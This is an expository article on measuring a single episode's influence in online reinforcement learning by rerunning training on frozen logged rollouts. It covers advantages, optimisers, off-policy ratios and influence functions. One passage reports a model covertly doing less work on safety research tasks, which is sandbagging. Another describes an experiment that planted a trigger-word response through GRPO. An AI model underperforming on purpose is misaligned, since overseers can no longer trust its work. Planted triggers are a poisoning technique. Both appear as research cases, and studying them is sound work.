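# Measuring an episode's influence in online reinforcement learning by rerunning training on the same logged rollouts without it

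## Background: how a model trained on its own episodes depends on each of them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the results and making the better-scoring actions more likely. This model is called the policy. In online reinforcement learning, the policy also generates its own training data. It makes a batch of attempts at a task, an algorithm adjusts it based on their scores, and the adjusted policy makes the next batch. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use the method in the later stages of training large language models.

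An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, with its actions and its reward. For a language model, an episode is usually one answer to one prompt, and each token of the answer (a word or a piece of a word) counts as an action. A training run uses many episodes, and most of them change the model somewhat. Asking how much one particular episode changed the model requires care, because a model that had never learned from that episode would have behaved differently and so produced different episodes afterwards.

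### One round of training

Online training proceeds in rounds, which *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides into two phases. First, the current policy acts with its parameters fixed until it has filled a buffer with fresh episodes. Then the algorithm updates the parameters on small batches drawn from that buffer. The next round starts with the updated policy and a new buffer.

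Before updating the policy, the algorithm converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation. This comparison is needed because a reward of 7 is better than usual for a policy that averages 5 but worse than usual for one that averages 9. If a language model answers an arithmetic question four times, and two answers are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the average reward is 1/2. The right answers then have an advantage of +1/2 and the wrong ones −1/2. If all four answers had been right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question in that round.

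The basic policy-gradient update then reads:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat{A}_j \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_j \mid s_j)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameters at the start of round $k$, and $\pi_{\theta_k}(a_j \mid s_j)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_j$ in situation $s_j$. The sum runs over the $N$ actions in the batch, $\hat{A}_j$ is the estimated advantage of each action, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $a_j$ more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the update as depending on the product of that direction and a number for how good the action was, so a positive number raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. In the simplest case, an episode contributes a few terms to the sum, and removing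 the episode from its round means deleting those terms.

Most current systems use a refinement of this update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several passes over each batch. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set proportion (20 per cent in the best-performing variant) from its value when the policy collected the batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, keeps that limit but drops the second model that PPO trains to estimate average reward. Instead, it samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the arithmetic example, the division would turn the advantages of +1/2 and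 −1/2 into +1 and −1. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a single update after each round of sampling.

Each update slightly changes the policy that generates the next batch. Suppose one of the two right answers checked its result by working backwards. The update makes this kind of check a little more likely, so the next batch probably contains more answers that use it, and if those also earn good rewards, it becomes more likely still. Hu and colleagues call this a circular dependency between data and model.

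### Data attribution

Data attribution is the attempt to trace a trained model's behaviour back to the items it trained on. Researchers usually ask how the final model would differ without a given item. The most literal measure of this is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the trained model's behaviour changes when they remove one item and repeat the training.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the study of training data's influence to statisticians who worried about outliers in linear regression, where a single point can tilt a fitted line arbitrarily far. A small regression can feasibly be refitted once for every data point, leaving out a different point each time, but a large network would need a full training run for each item. Practical work therefore relies on estimates, among them influence functions, which are derivatives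 that predict the leave-one-out effect from a tiny change in one item's weight in training.

Computing how much the behaviour has changed requires a target function, which assigns the final model a number, such as its expected reward or the probability that it gives a certain answer. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an influence question must also specify what happens to the item (removal, or some change of weight) and what training process runs afterwards. Using an image classifier simple enough to allow near-exact answers, they found that changing any of these three choices could change how the training examples ranked by influence. Two attribution methods can therefore rank the same data differently without either being wrong. In online reinforcement learning, the difficult choice is the training process, because that process also produces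 the data.

### Two routes to the final model

An early episode can reach the final model in two ways, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, call the optimisation path and the sampling path:

```
Through the parameters:
episode → its update → shifted parameters
        → later updates start from a different place → final model

Through later episodes:
episode → its update → shifted policy
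        → different later episodes → different updates → final model
```

An episode would affect later updates through the parameters even if every later episode stayed exactly the same. The gradient in the update formula depends on the current parameters. If the parameters change in round one, the same round-two episode produces a somewhat different step, so round three also starts from different parameters. Over many rounds, the original change may shrink or grow. This also happens in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, which is the setting most attribution methods were designed for.

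An episode in an online run can also affect training by changing which episodes are collected later, whereas deleting one photograph from a fixed collection leaves the others unchanged. Deleting an episode changes the policy and therefore the probabilities of its next actions, so the run may collect different episodes with different rewards. Training on those episodes changes the parameters again, so a different episode in round three also affects what the policy samples in round four.

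The second route is hard to follow because sampling is random and an ordinary gradient does not pass through it. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by staying within a single round, where the buffer is fixed, and scoring each record by its effect on that round's update. These scores leave out effects on later rounds. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful over one round but were beneficial by the end of training, and vice versa. Scoring within the round also tended to overrate records from late in an episode. Measuring a record's effect on the finished model requires following that effect through the later rounds and deciding what those rounds contain.

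### Two readings of "remove the first episode"

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) illustrates the decision with the smallest possible example, a two-round bandit. A bandit is a machine with several levers, each paying out with a probability the learner doesn't know. Suppose there are two levers, left and right, and the learner starts with no preference. A payout makes the learner more likely to pull the same lever again, and a pull that doesn't pay out changes nothing.

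In the first episode, the learner pulls the left lever and is rewarded, which makes it more likely to pull left again. In the second, it pulls left, is rewarded again, and ends with a strong preference for left. Removing the first episode here means cancelling the update that followed from it.

One option is to keep the second episode as logged. The learner then starts round two without a preference, trains on the record "left, paid", and ends up preferring left, though less strongly than the original learner did. The log and the update rule fully determine this counterfactual learner, so anyone who has both can compute it.

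The other way is to draw the second episode again. A learner without a preference is as likely to pull right as left. If it pulls right and wins, it ends up leaning right. If it pulls right and wins nothing, it still has no preference. If it pulls left and wins, it ends up leaning left as before. One then has to average the target function over these possible learners. Computing that average requires the machine itself or knowledge of its odds, because the log doesn't record what the right lever would have paid.

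The first episode was partly why the learner pulled left in round two. Keeping the logged second pull treats that pull as given, so the first episode's measured influence leaves out its effect on the pull, whereas drawing the second pull again includes that effect.

Rerunning training on the logged history without one episode gives the frozen-history effect, which papers call replay influence or replay-LOO (for leave-one-out). Letting the altered policy generate its own later episodes instead gives the fresh-rollout effect, also called interventional influence or RL-LOO. On a fixed dataset, as Rege points out, the two effects are the same, which is why earlier papers didn't need to distinguish them. In online training, they can differ enough to have opposite signs.

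### Why people ask

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) lists dataset curation, the detection of poisoned data, unlearning and credit for contributors among the uses of leave-out effects on fixed datasets. Several of these uses carry over to online training, where finding the source of an unwanted habit is perhaps the easiest example to picture. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. The next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training before anyone found the root cause, and employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in OpenAI's coding tool.

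OpenAI has been less successful at explaining another habit. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report of November 2026, the company found that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did less of the work on safety research tasks than on matched tasks with a different framing. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points. One automatic grader had scored this behaviour relatively favourably, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader was the cause. Both investigations looked for the cause among reward signals and datasets. Attributing behaviour to individual episodes would locate the cause more precisely, if it worked.

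In a small experiment reported in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) deliberately taught a language model of 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first with a few supervised examples and then through GRPO with a bonus reward for some of the rollouts that contained the answer. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that drew the answer by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Leaving out the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, changed nothing. There were only twenty test prompts, so the smallest drop is three prompts, and in the first run the model still gave the planted answer about 65 per cent of the time because the supervised examples had already taught it. The contrast with random removal is still clear, but it concerns a group of episodes with a known common cause, whose effect is much easier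 to detect than that of a single episode.

A more routine reason to measure influence is to filter out bad data. In FrozenLake, a simple grid game, Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records included bad moves with positive advantages and good moves with negative ones, which pushed the policy the wrong way. Dropping the harmful records in each round let the policy reach higher rewards from fewer episodes. Liu and colleagues built a filter that takes later rounds into account, and it outperformed both plain PPO and filtering within the round. For language models, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to correct answers that rest on spurious reasoning, which a reward for the final answer alone cannot catch. A filter needs scores during training, so it cannot wait for retraining and relies on estimates that take little compute.

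Pathak and Krishna (2026) consider deletion in *Who Taught the Robot That?* They imagine a robot in a shared home that several people correct over a period of weeks, until one of them withdraws consent and wants their influence removed. This robot learns by imitating corrections and has no reward to maximise, but its data depend on its past in the same way. If one person has taught it to use the lower of two gaps in a wall, the next person corrects a robot that already heads for the lower gap, so those corrections reflect the first person's teaching. Pathak and Krishna aim for the robot that would exist if the person had never been there. They can compute it because their users are scripts in a simulation, so they can run the whole deployment again without that person. A real operator cannot ask the rest of the household to repeat weeks of corrections, but can use the log to rerun the recorded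 updates in their original order, leaving out that person's sessions.

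## The definition: the same log, the same updates, one episode fewer

Rerunning training on a log requires the starting model, the logged episodes in order, and the rule that turned them into updates. Rege combines these in a short recursion that defines the frozen-history effect for any training algorithm. But the recursion doesn't specify how to remove one episode from an update that pools many. Common algorithms allow several ways to do this, and they can give different results for the same episode and log.

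### The rerun as a recursion

Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's state before step $t$, and let $z_t$ be the item that the log holds for that step. The state includes everything that training carries forward, which is usually more than the policy's parameters. An update map $U_t$ takes the state, the item and a weight $w_t$, and returns the next state. At weight 1 the learner makes its ordinary update. At weight 0 it sees the item but doesn't learn from it. Rerunning training on a fixed log of $T$ items then means computing

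$$\theta^{(w)}_1 = \theta_1, \qquad \theta^{(w)}_{t+1} = U_t\big(\theta^{(w)}_t,\, z_t,\, w_t\big)$$

With every weight at 1, this retraces the original run. Setting $w_k = 0$ and keeping the others at 1 removes item $k$. Nothing changes before step $k$. After it, the update map receives the same logged items but starts from a different state, so it produces different updates.

If $F$ is the target function, the frozen-history effect is the difference between the two final models:

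$$\Delta_k = F\big(\theta^{(w_k=0)}_{T+1}\big) - F\big(\theta_{T+1}\big)$$

A negative value means that the episode had raised $F$. Rege also defines an infinitesimal version, the derivative of $F$ with respect to the item's weight, taken at the original run:

$$I_k = \frac{d}{dw_k}\, F\big(\theta^{(w)}_{T+1}\big)\Big|_{w_k=1}$$

Following this slope from weight 1 to weight 0 gives $\Delta_k \approx -I_k$, the kind of estimate influence functions provide.

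Rege's two-lever bandit is small enough to compute both by hand. When the learner pulls left and wins, its probability $p_t$ of pulling left changes according to

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_t) + \eta\, \frac{w_t}{p_t}$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.5, the learner starts with no preference, and both logged episodes read "left, paid". The probability of pulling left then develops as follows:

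| | Start | After episode 1 | After episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.843 |
| Rerun without episode 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

If the target function is the final probability of pulling left, the frozen-history effect of the first episode is 0.731 − 0.843 = −0.112. The derivative is 0.108, which gives a close estimate of −0.108. The second episode is identical in both runs, but it adds 0.68 to the log-odds in the original run and 1 in the rerun, where the learner was less likely to pull left. The larger update in the rerun offsets part of the effect of removing the first episode.

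### Three choices behind any influence claim

Rege, like Li and colleagues, requires an attribution question to specify what to remove, what happens to later data, and what to measure at the end. For the frozen-history effect, we remove an episode from the round in which it occurred, keep all later data as logged, and measure the target function on the final model.

Hu and colleagues' one-round scores differ from this definition in all three respects, because they concern single records, stop at the end of the round and describe a nearby checkpoint. The replay-LOO in *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper, is a frozen-history effect, while Liu and colleagues' RL-LOO is a fresh-rollout effect.

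For ordinary training on a fixed dataset, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of removing an example from the one training step that used it. Identical examples can then have different effects if the model trained on them at different times. Likewise, two identical answers that a language model gave in different rounds count as two episodes and can have different effects.

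An episode can also enter training many times, once in each of PPO's passes over the batch. In a control task, the episode is split into a long series of separate records, one for each action. Liu and colleagues define removal for one record in one minibatch. In their experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, training made 20 passes over each batch, so removing a record from one minibatch leaves its 19 other occurrences in place. Removing the whole episode means setting the weight to 0 for all its records in every pass.

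### Removing one term from an average

Rege's recursion has one item per step, whereas a real training step usually uses a batch, so the update map must specify what to do with a batch in which one member has weight 0. Whenever the algorithm computes something from several episodes together, one can either freeze the result, treating it as part of the log, or recompute it from the episodes that remain. If no episode is removed, both options reproduce the original run exactly, so a successful trial rerun shows that the log is complete but doesn't help to choose between them.

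The simplest case is the number by which the algorithm divides when it averages gradients over a batch. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, delete the missing example's gradient from the sum but still divide by the original batch size. Liu and colleagues do the same. Wang and colleagues define their updates with sums rather than averages, so the question doesn't arise. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of a batch of $b$ episodes and $g_j$ the gradient of the removed one. The two options then give

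$$\text{old divisor:}\ \ \bar g - \frac{g_j}{b} \qquad\qquad \text{new divisor:}\ \ \bar g + \frac{\bar g - g_j}{b-1}$$

Removing an episode whose gradient equals the average leaves the step unchanged with the new divisor, but makes it slightly smaller with the old one. A larger batch doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks both this discrepancy and the effect of removing one episode. The discrepancy matters most when the episodes in a batch mostly push the policy in the same direction.

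Hara and colleagues also keep the original sequence of small batches and leave a gap where the missing example was. Training code usually shuffles a buffer before splitting it into batches, and a buffer with one record fewer will generally shuffle differently, even from the same random seed. If the rerun reshuffled the shorter buffer, every batch in that round would contain a different mix of records from the original.

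### Advantages that depend on the other episodes

In GRPO, the ambiguity can decide whether a whole group of answers has any effect. *CoRPO* (2025) writes GRPO's comparison with the group average in its simplest form, without dividing by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, their mean is 0.25, and the advantages are +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The table shows what remains after removing the right answer from this group, and after removing one right answer from a group that has two.

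| Logged rewards | Original advantages | One right answer removed, advantages frozen | One right answer removed, advantages recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 |

With frozen advantages, the first group still pushes the learner away from the three wrong answers, even though the right answer is gone. With recomputed advantages, the learner learns nothing from the question, because the wrong answers were worse than average only when the right one was included. Recomputing therefore attributes the group's entire update to the right answer, while freezing attributes to it only the push towards that answer. In the second group, recomputing gives the other right answer a stronger push than before and the wrong answers a weaker one.

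Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Removing the group's only right answer makes that deviation zero, and the normalised advantage is then undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as in the formula in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025), so the advantages are zero instead.

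DAPO, a training method described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), complicates this further by discarding groups whose answers all receive the same reward. The group that lost its only right answer would therefore drop out of the batch. A live run would replace it by generating answers to another question, but the log doesn't contain those answers.

Recomputing the advantages also makes the derivative a poor predictor of the effect of removal. Suppose the right answer in the first group has weight $w$, both in its own gradient term and in the group's statistics. With only the mean subtracted, the group's whole update is proportional to $w/(w+3)$. With division by the standard deviation, it is proportional to $\sqrt{w}$. Removing the right answer eliminates the whole update in both cases, but extrapolating from the slope at $w=1$ predicts a loss of only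 75 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. With frozen advantages and a plain gradient step, the update is linear in $w$, so the derivative predicts that step exactly and any error arises later.

This matters in Nautiyal's planted-behaviour experiment, where each group had four answers. Nautiyal points out that the bonuses for planted answers made rewards differ within groups, and that a group whose rewards were all equal contributed nothing to training. Removing a planted answer and recomputing can therefore cancel the whole group's update, including the push away from its ordinary answers.

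Researchers who train on only some of the generated answers have used both options. *MOA* (2025), a method for training role-playing models, keeps the full group's mean and standard deviation and gives removed answers an advantage of zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another method, CPPO, which discards answers with small advantages and leaves the terms for the others unchanged. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) instead recomputes the statistics from the selected answers so that their advantages sum to zero. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems, this worked better than using the full group's statistics. *GRPODropout* (2026) also recentres the advantages after deleting answers. It argues that off-centre advantages cause unwarranted changes in the probabilities of answers the model never sampled,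 which makes training unstable.

These results concern how well a model trains when many answers are missing, so they don't establish which option is right for measuring the influence of a single answer. They matter to anyone who measures influence to filter data. If the training code will recompute advantages after dropping an episode, the measurement should recompute them too. Freezing the advantages is better for isolating the contribution of the episode's own gradient terms.

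The same question arises on a larger scale in PPO, because many implementations normalise advantages across an entire batch. Suppose 99 records have advantages of about +1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, and one record has an advantage of 10. Removing the outlier lowers the standard deviation from about 1.4 to about 1, so recomputing the normalisation increases the other normalised advantages by roughly 40 per cent in magnitude. Removing a typical record changes each of the others only slightly, but the total change across all of them may not be small compared with the one missing term.

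### The critic and the optimiser

The removed episode also helped to train the critic, PPO's second model, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. PPO implementations usually calculate advantages from prediction errors of the form

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ within the episode, $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction from the situation at that time, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. An action's advantage is a weighted sum of these errors over the following time steps.

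If the removed episode had an unusually high reward, a critic trained without it may predict lower returns in later rounds. The later logged episodes would then have higher advantages, and training would reinforce their actions more strongly. Including this effect requires retraining the critic without the episode and using it to recompute the later advantages. If the later advantages stay as logged, retraining the critic doesn't change the policy unless the two models share parameters. Removing the episode from the policy's training but not the critic's measures its direct contribution to the policy. All three calculations are valid on a fixed log.

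The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, and it may have a memory of its own. Most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and its square. Leaving out AdamW's weight decay, the update is

$$m \leftarrow m + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m), \qquad v \leftarrow v + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

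where each arrow replaces the old value with a new one, the hats mark a correction for the averages' starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An episode's gradient stays in both averages after its own step. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, its share of the first average falls to about a third after ten steps, while its share of the second takes almost 700 steps to halve.

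In plain gradient descent, one can remove an example after the step by adding its contribution back to the parameters. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* why this fails with AdamW. AdamW's running average of squared gradients depends on the square of the whole batch's gradient, so the example has no separate contribution to undo. They instead subtract the example's gradient from the batch gradient before the optimiser uses it, then track how this changes the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages. An exact rerun should also leave out the episode before the optimiser step, and recompute both averages from that round onwards. Reusing the logged averages would leave traces of the removed episode in every later step.

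Adam also complicates the meaning of weight 0. In Rege's bandit, an episode with weight 0 leaves the learner unchanged. But Adam still moves the parameters when a batch has no gradient left after the removal, because its running average of gradients still includes earlier ones. Skipping the step would give a different result and would also shift any learning-rate schedule that counts steps. Since weight 0 means that the learner saw the episode without learning from it, the natural reading is to keep the step with a zero gradient.

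A cap on the size of the gradient also makes each episode's contribution depend on the rest of the batch. Liu and colleagues used such a cap in their language-model experiment, scaling down any gradient whose length exceeded 1. When a batch's gradient exceeds the cap, removing one episode changes the scaling of all the others. Recomputing the scaling in the rerun is the obvious choice, because the cap is meant to limit the step that the learner actually takes.

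### Later episodes as off-policy data

From the next round onwards, the rerun learner trains on episodes that a slightly different policy generated. In other words, they are off-policy data. PPO and GRPO were designed for episodes that come from the current policy or one only a few updates old, and they monitor the difference with a probability ratio:

$$r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

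In the original run, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is both the policy that generated the batch and the policy at the start of the update. In the rerun, these are two different policies, and either could be used as the denominator.

Suppose first that the denominator stays as logged. If the original policy gave an action a probability of 0.5 and the rerun policy gives it 0.35 at the start of the round, the ratio starts at 0.7, below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8. If the action has a negative advantage, the record contributes no gradient, because clipping treats the difference between the two runs as a reduction already made within the round. If the advantage is positive, the record still counts, but with a weight of 0.7. A record with a positive advantage stops contributing if its ratio starts above the usual upper limit of 1.2.

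Using the rerun policy's own probability avoids this. The ratio then starts at 1, and clipping limits the rerun policy's steps as usual. However, the update treats the logged actions as if the rerun policy had chosen them. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025), which reuses recent answers to save computation, notes that naive reuse biases the estimated gradient. Its method therefore divides by the probability under the policy that generated each answer.

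A third option separates the two roles. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, 2021) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which collected the data, from the proximal policy, which updates are kept close to. A rerun would then correct for the logged policy's choices but measure the size of each step from the rerun policy. In the paper's experiments, PPO's performance quickly deteriorated when it trained on data from several rounds earlier, unless the two policies were separate. The gap between the rerun policy and the logged policy should usually be much smaller than in those experiments, at least at first, but it can grow over a long run.

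Rege's bandit involves a similar choice because its update divides by the probability of the pull. In the example above, the rerun used its own probability for the second pull, 0.5, whereas the learner that made the pull had a probability of 0.731. If the rerun divides by the learner's probability instead, with the same log, episodes and target function, it ends at 0.665 rather than 0.731, and the effect of the first episode changes from −0.112 to −0.179.

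Using the logged denominator also brings back part of the episode's effect on later sampling, which the frozen-history effect is supposed to leave out. Dividing by the probability under the sampling policy gives more weight to logged actions that the rerun policy would have chosen more often, and less to those it would have chosen less often. This reweighting is a standard way to estimate what a different policy would have experienced.

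Some algorithms limit updates with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. If the reference is a fixed model, such as the language model before reinforcement learning, removing the episode doesn't change it. But in the KL version of PPO that Liu and colleagues use, the reference is the policy at the start of each round. Reusing the logged reference in the rerun would pull the learner back towards the original run in every round, which would tend to reduce the measured effect. Using the rerun's own policy avoids this, and Liu and colleagues do so when they retrain on filtered data. Some systems subtract the KL penalty from the reward before logging it. The logged reward then depends on the original policy, so the log should store the task reward and the penalty separately.

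### What to log and what to declare

Hara and colleagues store the batch membership, learning rate and parameters at every step because their estimator needs them. An exact rerun needs only one saved copy of the parameters, from before the removed episode's first update, because the two runs are identical until then. It also needs the full content of the episodes. Nautiyal's training logs contained only hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, so the later analysis of individual rollouts had to use newly generated answers instead. Nautiyal also found that one run had resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed the files of the two, even though it had passed a simple check that training had taken place.

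For a rerun, the log should contain:

- The learner's complete state at a checkpoint before the removed episode's first update, including the critic, the optimiser's averages and its step count, together with any fixed reference model.
- Every episode used after that checkpoint, with its prompt or observations, its actions or tokens, its task rewards and the point where it ended.
- The probability that the generating policy gave to each action, and the advantages that the original run used.
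- The members of each small batch, in order, for every pass.
- The learning rate, clipping limits and penalty strength at each step, including any values that the code adjusted during training, and any passes that it cut short.
- The code version, numerical precision and random seeds, although two identical reruns may still differ slightly because of hardware noise.

Anyone who publishes a frozen-history effect should declare:

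- Whether the removal covers a whole episode or a single record, and all passes or only one.
- Whether the batch divisor stays the same.
- Whether the group and batch statistics behind the advantages are frozen or recomputed, and what happens to a group with no remaining differences in reward.
- Whether the critic also trains without the episode, and whether its new predictions change later advantages.
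- Whether the optimiser rebuilds its running averages, and what it does with an empty batch.
- Which policy supplies the denominator of the probability ratio, and which one the KL penalty uses as its reference.
- The target function, the checkpoint at which it is measured, and whether the number comes from an actual removal or from the derivative.

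## Why this is the question offline influence functions ask

Statisticians devised influence functions for data that exist before training begins. Rerunning training on a frozen log also uses a fixed dataset, with one episode removed, so the frozen-history effect belongs with the influence measures for fixed datasets. But researchers use "influence" for two different quantities on such datasets, and the frozen-history effect corresponds to only one of them.

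### The inverse-Hessian formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the statisticians' formula to modern machine learning. They assume that training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ items. To study one item $z$, they give its loss a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and work out where the minimum moves:

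$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \Big\{ R(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \Big\}, \qquad R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ cancels the item's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

The derivation takes three steps. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. For a small $\epsilon$ the minimum moves only a little, and since $\nabla R$ was zero at the old minimum, its new value is roughly $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement gives the influence function, and substituting $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removal:

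$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying the second expression by the gradient of the target function gives a predicted change in behaviour. Koh and Liang interpret the Hessian as the resistance of the other training items, so removing an item moves the parameters furthest in directions where the other items' losses barely change.

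Suppose the data are 1, 0 and 1, and the model is a single number that minimises the average of half the squared distance to them. The minimiser is the mean, 2/3. Without one of the 1s, it would be 1/2, a change of −1/6. The formula predicts −1/9, which is too small a change because the formula is accurate only when the removed item is a very small share of the data, and here it is a third. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the prediction is always $(n-1)/n$ times the true change, so with a thousand numbers the error is 0.1%.

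The formula requires that the loss be twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. It also assumes that removing $z$ leaves the other $n-1$ terms of the objective unchanged, which holds automatically on a fixed dataset. If the other items depended on the model, $R$ itself would change with $\epsilon$, and the derivation would need another term.

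### Freezing the log restores the premise

Offline influence functions assume that removing one item leaves the rest of the data unchanged. In an online run, that assumption is false for every item that comes after the removed one. Freezing the log makes it true by stipulation, so nobody has to show that the later episodes would have stayed the same. Someone who received the log without knowing that the model had generated the episodes would compute the same frozen-history effect.

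Rege approaches the connection from the other side, by asking when the decree is unnecessary. Suppose that, after item $k$, the probability of each new item may depend on earlier data but not on the state of the learner. Rege's Proposition 1 states that the fresh-rollout effect of item $k$ then equals the expected frozen-history effect:

$$\text{fresh-rollout effect of } k \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\Delta_k \,\big|\, z_1,\dots,z_k\,\big]$$

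The expectation runs over everything that could have followed, given the log up to and including item $k$.

For the proof, Rege writes the probability of any sequence of later items as a product of each item's probability given the history and the learner's state. Removing item $k$ changes the learner's state, but by assumption these probabilities don't depend on that state, so each sequence has the same probability with and without the item. The difference between the two average outcomes is therefore the average of the differences on each possible log, and each of those differences is a frozen-history effect.

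The two-lever bandit can illustrate this if a coin, instead of the learner, chooses the lever in the second episode. Each lever pays half the time, and the update rule and step size are the same as before. The first episode is again "left, paid", and the target function is the final probability of pulling left.

| Second episode | Chance | Original learner | Without episode 1 | Frozen-history effect |
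|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, paid | 1/4 | 0.843 | 0.731 | −0.112 |
| Right, paid | 1/4 | 0.298 | 0.269 | −0.029 |
| No payout | 1/2 | 0.731 | 0.500 | −0.231 |
| Average | | 0.651 | 0.500 | −0.151 |

The fresh-rollout effect is 0.500 − 0.651 = −0.151, the same as the average in the last column. The log that actually occurred, with "left, paid" twice, gives −0.112. The proposition equates the fresh-rollout effect with an average over possible logs, so the effect for a single log can still differ from it, even when the learner has no control over its data. A fixed dataset with a fixed order has only one possible continuation, so the two effects are equal.

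Online training always meets the condition in its final round. No episodes are collected after the last buffer, so removing an episode from that buffer has the same effect under both definitions. In earlier rounds, the learner affects the data it collects later, and Rege's formula for the fresh-rollout effect has an additional sampling term.

### Removing an item from a dataset or a step from a run

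The inverse-Hessian formula compares two minimisers. It treats the dataset as an unordered collection and uses only the final parameters, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, it gives identical examples identical scores no matter when the model trained on them. Hara and colleagues instead compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on successive small batches, that differ only in that one skips an item. This comparison gives a step-specific leave-one-out effect, which exists at every point of a run, whether or not the run has reached a minimum.

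These two quantities can disagree completely. Let a model consist of one number $x$, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each target it sees:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,(\text{target} - x)$$

If it sees the target 1 three times, the runs with and without the first step are as follows:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.271 |
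| Without step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.190 |

Skipping the first step lowers the end point by 0.081, because the run stopped well short of 1 and every step brought it closer. The leave-one-out change in the minimiser is zero, since the minimiser is 1 with either two or three copies of the target. The inverse-Hessian formula also gives exactly zero, because the item's gradient vanishes at $x = 1$. Zero is correct as a statement about the dataset, since the third copy adds no information, but it doesn't describe the step's effect on this run.

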